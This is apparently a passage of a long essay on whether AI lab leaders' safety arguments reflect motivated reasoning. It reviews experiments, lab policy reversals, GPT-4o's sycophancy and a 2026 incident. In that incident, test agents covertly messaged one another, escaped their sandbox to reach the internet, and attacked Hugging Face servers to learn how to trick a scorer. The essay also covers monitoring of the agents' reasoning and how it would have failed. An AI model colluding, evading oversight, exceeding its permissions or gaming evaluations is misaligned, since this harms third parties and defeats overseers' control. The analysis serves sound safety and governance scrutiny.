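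For example, suppose an executive's evidence supports odds of 3 to 7, or 30%, that releasing a model is safer than holding it back. Her wish for this to be true doubles the odds to 6 to 7, or 46%. She then sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, which takes her to 18 to 7, or 72%. A colleague with no stake who honestly started at 46% would also arrive at 72%, and the two would keep agreeing however much more evidence arrived. Little points out that critics therefore can't infer bias from how executives respond to information, and defenders can't rule it out by showing that a rational person could have responded the same way.

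Experiments that vary the order of information largely avoid the problem. Multiplying odds gives the same result in any order, so someone who updates correctly should reach the same conclusion whether she learns her stake early or late. Because the order is random, the groups have the same starting beliefs on average.

In *The Fake News Effect* (2022), the economist Michael Thaler gave people news that shouldn't change their minds at all. About 1,000 Americans answered numerical questions on subjects such as crime, climate change and gun laws, each giving a number that they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below. They were then told that the true answer was higher, or lower, than their guess. This message came either from "True News", which was always right, or from "Fake News", which was always wrong. They didn't know which, and had to estimate the probability that it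 was True News.

A participant says there is a 50% chance that the answer is above her guess. True News reports "higher" when the answer is above her guess and Fake News reports it when the answer is below, so by her estimate each source is equally likely to send that message. She therefore learns nothing from it about which source sent it. This is true whatever she believed at the start, because the message refers to her own midpoint.

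Thaler's model adds a term for wishes to the ordinary rule for updating:

logit P(T | x) = logit p + log [P(x | T) / P(x | F)] + φ [m(T, x) − m(F, x)]

Here *x* is the message, *T* and *F* mean that the source is True News or Fake News, and *p* is the probability of True News before the message arrives. The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. The function *m* measures how much the person would like each possibility to be true given the message, and φ measures how much these wishes affect her. In this experiment the middle term is log(½ / ½), which is zero. Someone with φ = 0 therefore answers *p*, and any lean from *p* towards the welcome message comes from the last term.

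Participants rated messages that suited their political party 9 percentage points more likely to be True News than messages that didn't (standard error 0.6 points). The effect was clear on eight of the nine political topics, and Thaler replicated the findings with a new sample a year later. If the two averages were 54.5% and 45.5%, partisan preference shifted beliefs in each direction as much as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. A bias of that size is easy to miss in a single judgement, but if it affected a person's reading of ten ambiguous reports in a row, it would multiply the odds by about six and take her from 50% to 86%. Thaler's estimate is for single messages and doesn't show that the bias accumulates this way.

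### Which stakes bias people

Thaler's participants had political loyalties at stake, and other motives may have a weaker effect. In later experiments, Thaler (2022, *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*) asked more than 1,500 people about topics such as infant mortality and childhood leukaemia survival, where one answer is plainly better news for the world. They rated good news as 0.2 points less likely to be true than bad news, with a standard error of 0.7, which is effectively no difference. With the same method, the gaps were 5.3 points for news that suited participants' own party and 8.5 points for news that they had performed well.

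Thaler concludes that the bias comes from motives such as wanting to think well of oneself or to persuade others, and not from happiness alone. An executive's belief that AI will cure diseases is therefore not suspect merely because it is pleasant. Her belief that her own company's lead makes the world safer is more suspect, because it flatters her and she can use it to persuade other people.

Having to argue for a position may influence people's conclusions more than belonging to a side does. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) describes two studies in which Americans considered real ballot propositions. In one, participants learned which party's politicians supported a proposition either before or after reading reasons for and against it, and the order made no difference. In the other, the experimenters randomly assigned participants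 to argue for or against the proposition. Among those who learned their position after reading, people who argued in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than people who argued against. When participants knew their position before reading, the difference was nearly 12%.

Lab leaders constantly argue for their strategy to investors, recruits and legislators, so they could become biased toward it even without owning shares. People who argue against the labs for a living could become biased in the same way. Little and Nunnari speculate that activists and politicians may be more prone to this bias than ordinary voters.

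The evidence on whether money alone biases people's conclusions is mixed. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026) reviews one earlier experiment in which people leaned towards outcomes that paid them more, and another in which they updated their beliefs roughly correctly. In Qiao's own experiment, participants saw a ball drawn from urn X or urn Y and estimated the chance that it came from X. The urns could be in either of two carts with different mixtures of colours, so the same colour of ball could be evidence for X or for Y, depending on the cart. In some rounds, participants earned more if the urn was X. This moved their estimates towards X by only 1.7 points on average.

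The effect of the money varied widely around this average. More than 60% of the participants weighed both carts, and the money shifted their estimates by 0.5 points. About 17% considered only the cart that best fitted the ball, and the money shifted their estimates by 8.4 points. An invented example shows why. Suppose a purple ball is drawn. In the first cart, 80% of the balls in X and 40% in Y are purple, and in the second, 45% in X and 80% in Y are. The second cart makes a purple ball slightly more likely, so someone who considers only that cart puts the chance of X at 36%. If a wish for X tips her towards the first cart, her estimate jumps to 67%. Someone who weighs both carts stays near 51%.

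Arguments about pausing AI have a similar structure. Rapid growth in computing power is a reason against a pause if the main danger is an overhang, but a reason for one if the main danger is that safety research can't keep up. Qiao's result suggests that money influences people more when they settle on one of these explanations than when they keep giving weight to both.

### Industry-funded drug trials

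The financial stakes in medical research are much larger than any experimenter can offer. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review published by Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing industry-funded and independent studies. Industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on whether a treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. If 50 out of every 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 64 of every 100 industry-funded ones would.

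This comparison isn't an experiment, and companies may fund the drugs that are most likely to work. A review by Heres and colleagues (2006) of trials that tested newer antipsychotic drugs against one another makes that explanation less satisfying. It found that 90% of the company-sponsored trials favoured the sponsor's drug, so rival companies could test the same two drugs and each come out ahead. Companies choose the doses, the patients and the measures of success before a trial begins. Lundh and colleagues found that industry-funded studies did no worse on most standard checks for bias, which suggests that these choices may matter more than carelessness or fraud.

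Conclusions also matched results less often in industry-funded papers than in independent ones. Readers can look for the same mismatch in a lab's documents without knowing anyone's motives, by comparing the detailed findings with the headline, as they can with OpenAI's safety overview and its launch page for Astra.

Medical reviewers found their pattern by comparing many trials of similar treatments from different sponsors. Measuring the effect of funding on AI safety research in the same way would require independent teams to test the same models for the same dangers, with access as good as the developer's. But a lab often designs, pays for and publishes the tests of its own model, and outsiders may have no comparable tests.

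### From students to chief executives

Most of the people in these experiments were students or online workers, playing for small sums over an hour or less. The finance and legal workers in Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's sample are closer to lab executives, although they reported their own occupations and advised on imaginary products. An executive may own shares worth millions, have held them for years, and work with people whose income depends on the same belief. All of this probably makes the bias stronger than it was in the experiments.

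Other differences could weaken it. Executives know far more about the subject than a student knows about a traffic accident, and they would suffer more from a disaster. Colleagues, regulators and journalists challenge them in a way that nobody challenged the students. Many lab leaders were also worried about AI before they had anything to gain from a particular answer, whereas the experimenters assigned the students their sides.

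Safety arguments rely on evidence that is much harder to interpret than a ball drawn from an urn, and it is unclear whether this leaves more room for wishful thinking. According to Qiao, one recent experiment found more wishful thinking when the evidence was ambiguous, while another found that the bias disappeared.

Executives also get less feedback. Experimenters could check a student's guess against the judge's award, but nobody may ever find out whether a pause that didn't happen would have raised the risk. A biased belief about pausing could therefore last for years.

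## Positions tested when their cost changed

Outsiders can't randomly assign financial stakes to labs, but events sometimes change how much it costs a lab to act on its own argument. If the cost rises and the evidence stays the same, someone with a reasoned belief should either keep acting on it or admit that doing so has become too expensive. Someone with a motivated belief is more likely to decide that the argument was never very strong, or that it now supports a less expensive option.

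Many positions require little sacrifice when a company first takes them. Astral Codex Ten compared OpenAI's 2023 essay on AGI to a hypothetical statement in which ExxonMobil promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. Since 2023, several of the labs' positions have come to require substantial sacrifices.

### Overhang and the search for chips

In February 2023 Altman argued that AGI would be safer if it arrived early, partly because less spare computing power would have built up by then. The argument did not require OpenAI to change anything, because it supported what the company was already doing. A year later it conflicted with something Altman wanted. Fortune (2024) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on unnamed sources, that he was seeking trillions of dollars to expand chip production and had spoken to the government of the United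 Arab Emirates. The reported sum, $7 trillion, was about 13 times the world's chip sales in 2023. Altman later denied having said that he was raising that amount. But the day before the report, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *5 Reasons For Altman's Bold $7 Trillion Bet*, he had posted that the world needed more chip factories, energy and data centres than people were planning to build.

More chips can add to the danger that Altman warned about. The defence that labs will use them as they arrive has two weaknesses. First, a lab that trains new models on a fifth of its chips and serves customers with the rest is using all of them, but it could switch them all to training and increase its training compute fivefold at once. Second, abundant chips would probably speed up takeoff, which Altman wanted to be slow. If one automated researcher needed 1,000 chips, a lab with 100,000 chips could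 run 100 of them, and a lab with ten million could run 10,000.

Someone who had reached the overhang argument by careful reasoning would have noticed the conflict. They might have dropped the chip plan, explained why overhangs no longer worried them, or paired the plan with the limit on computing growth that Altman's essay had said might one day be important. Altman gave other reasons for building. In February 2024 he called AI infrastructure crucial to economic competitiveness. When critics objected to the plan, he replied that people could work hard to secure the future or write newsletters about why it would fail. In August 2025, Insurance Journal's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Expects to Spend 'Trillions' on Infrastructure* quoted him as saying that it was "very rational" to keep investing, since he expected huge profits eventually. By November OpenAI had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion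 over eight years. CIOL, an Indian technology publication, reported his reasons for spending so much so early: data centres take years to build, demand already exceeded supply, and having too little computing power was a likelier and more serious risk to OpenAI than having too much. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says scaling up compute is the "literal key" to OpenAI's revenue growth* gives a commercial reason, though Altman also said that enough computing power might help to cure cancer.

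OpenAI has had opportunities to explain the change. *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, describes at length how the company's thinking had evolved but doesn't mention overhangs.

The best defence of Altman is that the overhang argument was never central to his thinking. He attributed it to "many of us" and gave it half a sentence, next to the claim that an early arrival would make coordination easier. People often include a supporting argument that they haven't thought through and later forget it. He may also have believed that abundant computing power would do enough good to outweigh a riskier takeoff, a respectable view, though his essay doesn't defend it. But on either account, concern about overhangs wasn't driving OpenAI's decisions. This is fairly strong evidence that Altman didn't have a reasoned belief in the argument, but almost no evidence about whether he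 cares about safety in general.

### Meta's open models

When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, it argued that outside developers would find and fix problems as they adapted the model. Fortune (2023) contrasted this with the view of Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who had said it would be obvious to everyone within a few years that open-sourcing AI was unwise. Zuckerberg went further in a July 2024 letter, quoted by LWN (2024), writing that open-source AI "will be safer than the alternatives". Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* recounted that he thought most of the dangers people worried about, including most of the catastrophic ones, involved unintended harm, and that open systems should be much safer in this respect because many people could examine them.

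Releasing its models openly cost Meta little in 2024, as Zuckerberg said, because the company didn't sell access to them. In 2025 it became more expensive. Llama 4 disappointed many developers that spring. Meta then paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and put its founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new superintelligence lab staffed with very highly paid researchers. The more a company spends on a model, the more it loses if rivals can copy and adapt it for free. Fortune (2025) gave this as the main commercial reason most labs keep their models closed.

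That July, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In April 2026 Meta released its next flagship, Muse Spark (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang*, 2026), without publishing the weights. Four months later it released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg urged Washington to lower the barriers to open models, according to the Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* (2026).

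Zuckerberg had given a reason for caution before the cost of openness rose. In April 2024, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta had not committed to releasing everything, and that it would keep a model closed if its capabilities changed qualitatively and releasing it seemed irresponsible. But the condition was so vague that only Zuckerberg could tell when a model had met it, and in his 2025 letter he didn't name a capability that had. If new evidence had changed his mind, he could also have explained what was wrong with his earlier argument that openness makes AI safer, which he had applied to the most extreme scenarios as well as to ordinary software faults.

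The return to openness in 2026 is harder to explain as caution. AI systems had become far more powerful over the previous year, so a worry about releasing superintelligence should have grown. Instead, Zuckerberg's August essay again argued that openness protects people against dangerous AI. He might say he was reassured because powerful open-weight models from other companies, many of them Chinese, had spread without a catastrophe. He might also say that Meta was following a sensible rule of opening only the models that are safe to open.

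Meta's conduct also fits a simpler rule of opening models when giving them away costs little. Llama cost little to give away in 2024, but Muse Spark would have cost a lot to give away in April 2026. Once Meta had a closed flagship to sell or build products on, it could publish a different model without giving up the flagship. This doesn't show that Zuckerberg is insincere. He may believe everything he has written about openness and find each part most convincing when it suits his company.

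### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind. The policy sorted models into safety levels by how dangerous their capabilities were and listed the safeguards each level required. If its models became more capable before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training until they were. Anthropic argued that this gave it a commercial reason to solve safety problems, because it could not otherwise keep building larger models, and it hoped competitors would adopt similar policies.

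Anthropic gave up little by making this promise in 2023, when it had modest revenue and its models were well below the dangerous levels. By February 2026 it was earning revenue at a rate of about $14 billion a year, had just raised another $30 billion, and could not easily rule out that its models had reached the higher levels. Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic replaced the old requirements with commitments to publish safety goals, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and regular Risk Reports on its models. It separately listed measures it thought the whole industry should take.

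Anthropic gave three reasons. Tests had often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others that action was urgent. American politics had turned against regulation. And one company acting alone might be unable to meet the requirements at the highest levels, such as protecting its models from theft by the most capable governments. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was blunter about competition, telling *Time* magazine that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors went ahead.

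Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, defended the new version in a long post. He wrote that he had pushed for the change for about a year and took significant responsibility for it. He argued that the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work by making people concentrate on satisfying the policy's wording even when other work would have reduced risk more. He also pointed out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to loosen its commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. The October 2024 version contained such a provision in a footnote. Karnofsky conceded that many readers had nevertheless understood the policy as a promise to stop unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression.

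Karnofsky has an obvious stake, since he works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. But he had expressed his main doubt before he worked there. In an essay of October 2023 he wrote that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, but that he was less sure whether a partial pause, which only some developers joined, would be good. He therefore didn't arrive at this doubt when the pledge became expensive. (He was already married to Amodei in 2023, so he didn't arrive at it without a stake either.)

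Critics answered that the promise had been valuable only because it was supposed to hold when it became hard to keep. Researchers had joined Anthropic, and policymakers had trusted it, partly because of a commitment that it dropped just as the commitment was about to matter. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, headlined its account *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, told *Time* that the change showed Anthropic moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. If he is right, Anthropic moved away from pausing as the evidence for it grew stronger.

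Some of Anthropic's reasons for withdrawing its promise were new. It had learned how ambiguous testing could be by doing it, and the politics had changed. Competition, which Kaplan emphasised, was not new. In September 2023 Anthropic had competitors that had made no comparable promise, and the argument about falling behind was already part of its reason for existing. But by 2026 it no longer expected others to follow. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks, but neither firmly committed to pause, and no American law required them to. A reasonable person could have made the promise in 2023 to get others to follow, and withdrawn it in 2026 because they hadn't.

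Anthropic's new promise is to pause only when it has a significant lead. This is consistent with the falling-behind argument, because a company two months ahead of its nearest competitor can pause for two months before losing the lead. But leads at the frontier have usually lasted for months at most, and Anthropic itself judges whether its lead is significant, so the new promise may never require it to pause.

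The falling-behind argument implies that a lab should support common rules, and Anthropic has done so more than its critics usually allow. It endorsed California's frontier AI law in 2025, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group supporting candidates who favour AI regulation. The donation was small beside the $30 billion it had just raised, but its larger competitors weren't making similar ones. On balance, the episode is strong evidence that the 2023 pledge did not bind Anthropic. It is weaker evidence about the company's sincerity, since Anthropic gave its competitive reason openly and didn't pretend that pausing had become unnecessary.

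### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI had anticipated a similar problem a year earlier. When it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it added that it might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, then announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. OpenAI made this revision publicly, whereas labs have made some other edits to their frameworks without announcing them.

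The argument rests on marginal risk. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, OpenAI's restrictions inconvenience honest customers without stopping many attackers. This reasoning goes wrong when several labs follow it. Suppose the rival's unprotected model creates a 2% chance of a catastrophic attack each year, and each lab that loosens its safeguards in response adds 0.2 points. Each lab can truthfully say it has added little, but if five labs do this, the risk rises to 3%. The clause also lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone else, since a lab that stays slightly more protective than its worst competitor complies with it.

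OpenAI had more money at stake in 2025 than when it first published the framework, because rivals with comparable models could win customers from it if its safeguards were slower or more restrictive. Someone persuaded by marginal risk alone would also want OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards when competitors strengthen theirs, because a dangerous model from OpenAI would then add more to the total risk. The clause covers only weakening safeguards, which saves OpenAI money.

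OpenAI had also once committed to a very different response to a close rival. In its 2023 essay, it cited a clause in its founding charter about helping other organisations to advance safety "instead of racing with them" in the late stages of AGI development. The two clauses don't strictly conflict, because the charter concerns rivals that care about safety and the framework concerns careless ones. But both cover a situation in which another lab pulls ahead, and the newer clause is much easier to follow.

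A defender could call this honest planning. OpenAI admitted in advance that competitive pressure might affect its safeguards, whereas Anthropic let people believe for more than two years that it would stop. OpenAI also wrote down its conditions, so if it loosens a safeguard and cites a rival, outsiders can check whether the rival's system was really high-risk and whether OpenAI's safeguards remained stricter. A lab that wanted only freedom of action could have written a vaguer clause, or left it out and revised the framework later. The clause is therefore about equally consistent with a reasoned belief in marginal risk and a convenient one. OpenAI's conduct when it next has a reason to use the clause will be better evidence than the wording.

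### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the week Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, it refused to let the American Defense Department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement. The department, which had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Officials threatened to cancel the contract, label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, or compel its cooperation under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over private industry. Amodei rejected the demand on 26 February, arguing that current AI systems were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values.

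The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for firms linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, and said it had kept similar limits.

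This case is an unusually clear test because Anthropic stood to lose more by holding its position in February 2026, while the evidence about the reliability of autonomous weapons hadn't changed. The contract was worth at most about 1.4% of the company's annual revenue. The supply-chain label was a much larger threat, since other firms that work for the military might have had to stop using Claude. Anthropic could not know how far the government would go when it refused.

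Anthropic may still have expected to gain something by refusing. It recruits on its reputation for principle and would have lost a great deal by giving way in public, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's American app chart within days of the refusal. Some sceptics think Anthropic was mainly protecting its power, since a lab that let the government dictate its models' behaviour once would find it hard to resist later. Such benefits are an alternative explanation to sincerity only to the extent that Anthropic foresaw them, and it was not obvious that being blacklisted by the president would lead to a surge in downloads.

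One harsh critic of the labs holds that their safety work consists of shallow habits that give way whenever they threaten the company's power. While the dispute was still open, the critic expected Anthropic to abandon its refusal, but promised to think better of the company if it lost the partnership at great cost and survived as a frontier lab. That is close to what happened, which weakens the case for the critic's view.

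The refusal shows that Anthropic will sometimes accept a loss to keep a position. It doesn't show that Anthropic's belief in staying at the frontier is well reasoned, because giving up a customer did not require the company to train or release models more slowly. A pessimist can therefore explain both events of that week by supposing that Anthropic keeps the principles that let it stay in the race and drops the one that might not.

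### When the evidence and the cost change together

Unlike in the Pentagon dispute, a lab usually learns something about AI at about the time it acquires more revenue, more competitors or a more capable model, so a change of position could be a response to any of them. As an invented example, suppose that when only the cost of a position rises, 10% of reasoned believers and 70% of motivated believers loosen it. Loosening then favours the motivated reading by seven to one. If relevant new evidence arrives at the same time, and 60% of reasoned believers and 75% of motivated ones loosen their position, the ratio falls to 1.25 to one, and outsiders learn almost nothing from the change.

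A company's change of position is less suspicious if it rests on grounds the company published before it had any interest in changing. Karnofsky's doubts about partial pauses count in his favour for this reason. But the published grounds must be specific enough to rule something out. Zuckerberg's 2024 proviso would have allowed Meta to release any model or keep it closed, so none of his later choices could have contradicted it.

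Outsiders can also check whether a company's changes of position sometimes favour caution and sometimes speed, as new evidence about AI should. If a lab had changed its position six times, and the evidence was equally likely to favour either each time, the chance of all six changes favouring speed would be one in 64. This calculation is only a starting point, because real evidence may lean one way and outsiders tend to hear about the changes that upset people.

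OpenAI's account of its own history shows how hard it can be to tell sincere reasoning from motivated justification. In a March 2025 statement, the company wrote that it used to see AGI as a sudden event, which justified extreme caution with weak models such as GPT-2, the text generator it initially withheld in 2019. It now saw AGI as one point in a series of ever more useful systems, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". This looks like a reasoned revision, because OpenAI named the old belief, the new belief and what followed from each. But Miles Brundage, who had led its policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. Fortune (2025) reported his concern that the new account tilts OpenAI towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Brundage had worked on the GPT-2 release, and he maintained that it already followed the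 gradual approach OpenAI now claimed to have learned, since the company published the model in stages and shared what it found at each one. If so, the new view did not correct a mistake made in 2019. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence extremely dangerous, wrote in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* that they found the company's message about the pace of progress confusing, and objected that it had left out difficulties it had acknowledged before.

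A later incident at OpenAI raises the question of symmetry more directly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. It concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

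If one outcome would support a belief, the opposite outcome must count against it. Suppose someone is 70% confident in iterative deployment and thinks the next release has an even chance of producing a serious surprise. If a surprise would raise her confidence to 80%, an uneventful release would have to lower it to 60%, because the two must average to her current 70%. A company that treats surprises as proof that deployment teaches it something, and smooth launches as proof that deployment is safe, will become more confident in iterative deployment whatever happens.

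Some of OpenAI's changes in position have been inconvenient for the company. In August 2026 it slowed its work on Astra, while Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause its own strongest models if it followed its safeguards. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) described this as a reversal of the companies' usual roles. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for voluntary slowing. Anyone who counts the 2025 revisions against OpenAI should also count these two moves in its favour, after allowing for what the company stood to lose by carrying on.

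## Predictions made for deployment, checked against events

Arguments for deploying AI imply predictions, and some are now old enough for outsiders to check against what has happened. Labs seldom state these predictions in a form that is easy to check, so the table restates five of the arguments as claims that events could contradict.

| Argument | Checkable claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
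| Learning from use | Public use reveals serious problems early, while the harm is small | Serious problems appear somewhere else first, or the lab's staff had already noticed them |
| Small steps | Each release is only a little stronger than the last, and the lab understands the last one first | The next model arrives before anyone has finished studying the current one |
| Time to adapt | Laws and institutions catch up between releases | They change only after an accident, or several models late |
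| Careful leadership | Rivals copy the safeguards of the most careful lab, including the expensive ones | Rivals copy the documents but not the sacrifices, or the leader retreats |
| Preventing jumps | Capabilities rise smoothly as long as labs keep building and releasing | A sudden jump happens without a pause before it |

### What OpenAI learned from the GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it also fuelled people's anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

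By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day. This is roughly what the case for iterative deployment predicts, since real use exposed a flaw within three days that the company's tests had missed, and the company could undo the release. OpenAI also learned how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it would have struggled to discover in a lab.

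But some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the launch that the model "felt" slightly off. Its researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, although the launch process included no test for sycophancy. The automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, so OpenAI launched it despite the testers' unease. OpenAI corrected the mistake after public use, but might have avoided it by listening to its own staff.

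User feedback probably contributed to the problem too. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check, since people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) describes a more general danger. When people's use of one model influences the training of the next, it acts as a hidden reward that developers find hard to understand or control. This reward can work against safety training, and the damage can be hard to detect until deployment. So a lab that learns from use needs some way besides users' approval to tell whether it is learning the right thing.

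A lab can find some of these faults without exposing the public to them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which a new model writes the next reply in recent conversations with a model already in use. An automated audit then looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and after the release the developers check their estimates against what happened. In an invented example, the old model flattered users in 12 of every 10,000 replies, the simulation predicts 30 for the new one, and the real figure is 25. The developers got the direction right and overestimated the rate by a fifth. The method covers only one reply at a time, so it may miss problems that build up over a long conversation. It also needs conversations from an earlier release, which is a reason to deploy some model, but it weakens the claim that a lab has to release each new model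 to discover its faults.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

A much more serious failure began inside OpenAI, which in July 2026 was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI intended its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how the agents found ways to leave messages for one another, reach the internet and break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An experimental model that OpenAI had no plans to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, now a public product, played a smaller part.

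Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents. An agent left the first message on 12 May, and an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access later that month. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system in early July, and the agents soon restored their message board. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

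At OpenAI's request, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent a total of six days at its offices and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Forlini's summary in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the test's answers by cheating. Most of them joined the attack to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

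Public use hadn't revealed this danger, largely because OpenAI ran the test under conditions its customers never encounter. It left out many of the safeguards in its public products, gave some agents far more reasoning time than customers get, and set tasks that might have no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. A lab can evidently do serious harm without releasing anything, so releasing weaker products first doesn't guarantee that failures will start small. This is a problem for the labs' argument and for any critic who thinks a model is safe as long as the lab doesn't release it.

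A defender can point out that serving customers had taught OpenAI how to build useful protections. In a test that OpenAI designed after the incident, the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI maintains in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that its production safeguards would have identified the activity as unsafe. It also estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved that system after studying the incident, so the estimate may overstate how well the July version would have worked. In any case, OpenAI wasn't running any such monitoring on these tests.

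The outside investigation confirmed only part of OpenAI's account. OpenAI limited it to 7–13 July, which left out the earlier warnings and the later breach of its own systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) gives the same dates. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that Greenblatt jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because the team had relied so heavily on AI to read the records. However, the investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

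### Whether labs publish what deployment teaches them

If labs release models partly so that everyone can learn from them, they should publish a good deal about what goes wrong in use. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They classified 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research, then searched titles and abstracts for terms connected with risky uses, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, factual errors and copyright.

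After adjusting for shared authorship, they found such terms in 67 of the companies' 1,527 papers (4%) and 217 of the universities' 3,578 (6%). The companies have detailed records of how people use their models, and the universities mostly don't. If the companies were publishing what they learned from deployment, their share should have been higher than the universities'. Only six of the companies' papers dealt with behavioural risks such as sycophancy, addictive design and persuasion. OpenAI released its sycophantic update the month after the data ended.

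The count misses papers that don't use the search keywords, and Strauss and colleagues excluded the labs' system cards. The gap between 4% and 6% is also small. The strongest finding is that everyone neglected these subjects, including the people with the best data.

The labs have also published other accounts of what happens after release. In a 2025 report on misuse, Anthropic described people using Claude for recruitment fraud, malware and networks of political bots. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge the report but object that Anthropic didn't follow it with enough research on safeguards. They also object that companies mostly disclose malicious use and say little about harm from ordinary commercial use. Disclosing a user's fraud hurts a company less than disclosing a defect in its own product.

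OpenAI's accounts of GPT-4o and the Hugging Face attack describe its own failures in considerable detail, but in both cases outsiders already knew that something had gone wrong. Researchers later found what was probably another group of OpenAI agents, which had escaped onto the internet from May and turned a German website into a message board. WYSO reported the researchers' conclusion that OpenAI seemed to know about this activity and never disclosed it. Other labs have been somewhat more forthcoming since the Hugging Face attack. Axios noted that Anthropic and Meta had both said their models had broken into real systems during testing.

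Strauss and colleagues blame the research gaps on commercial incentives and on the labs' concern with existential risk. The second doesn't involve bad faith, because a researcher who sincerely believes that future models could kill everyone has a good reason to spend little time on medical chatbots. But labs that reason this way can't also claim to be learning most of what matters from how people use today's products.

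### How much time the releases left

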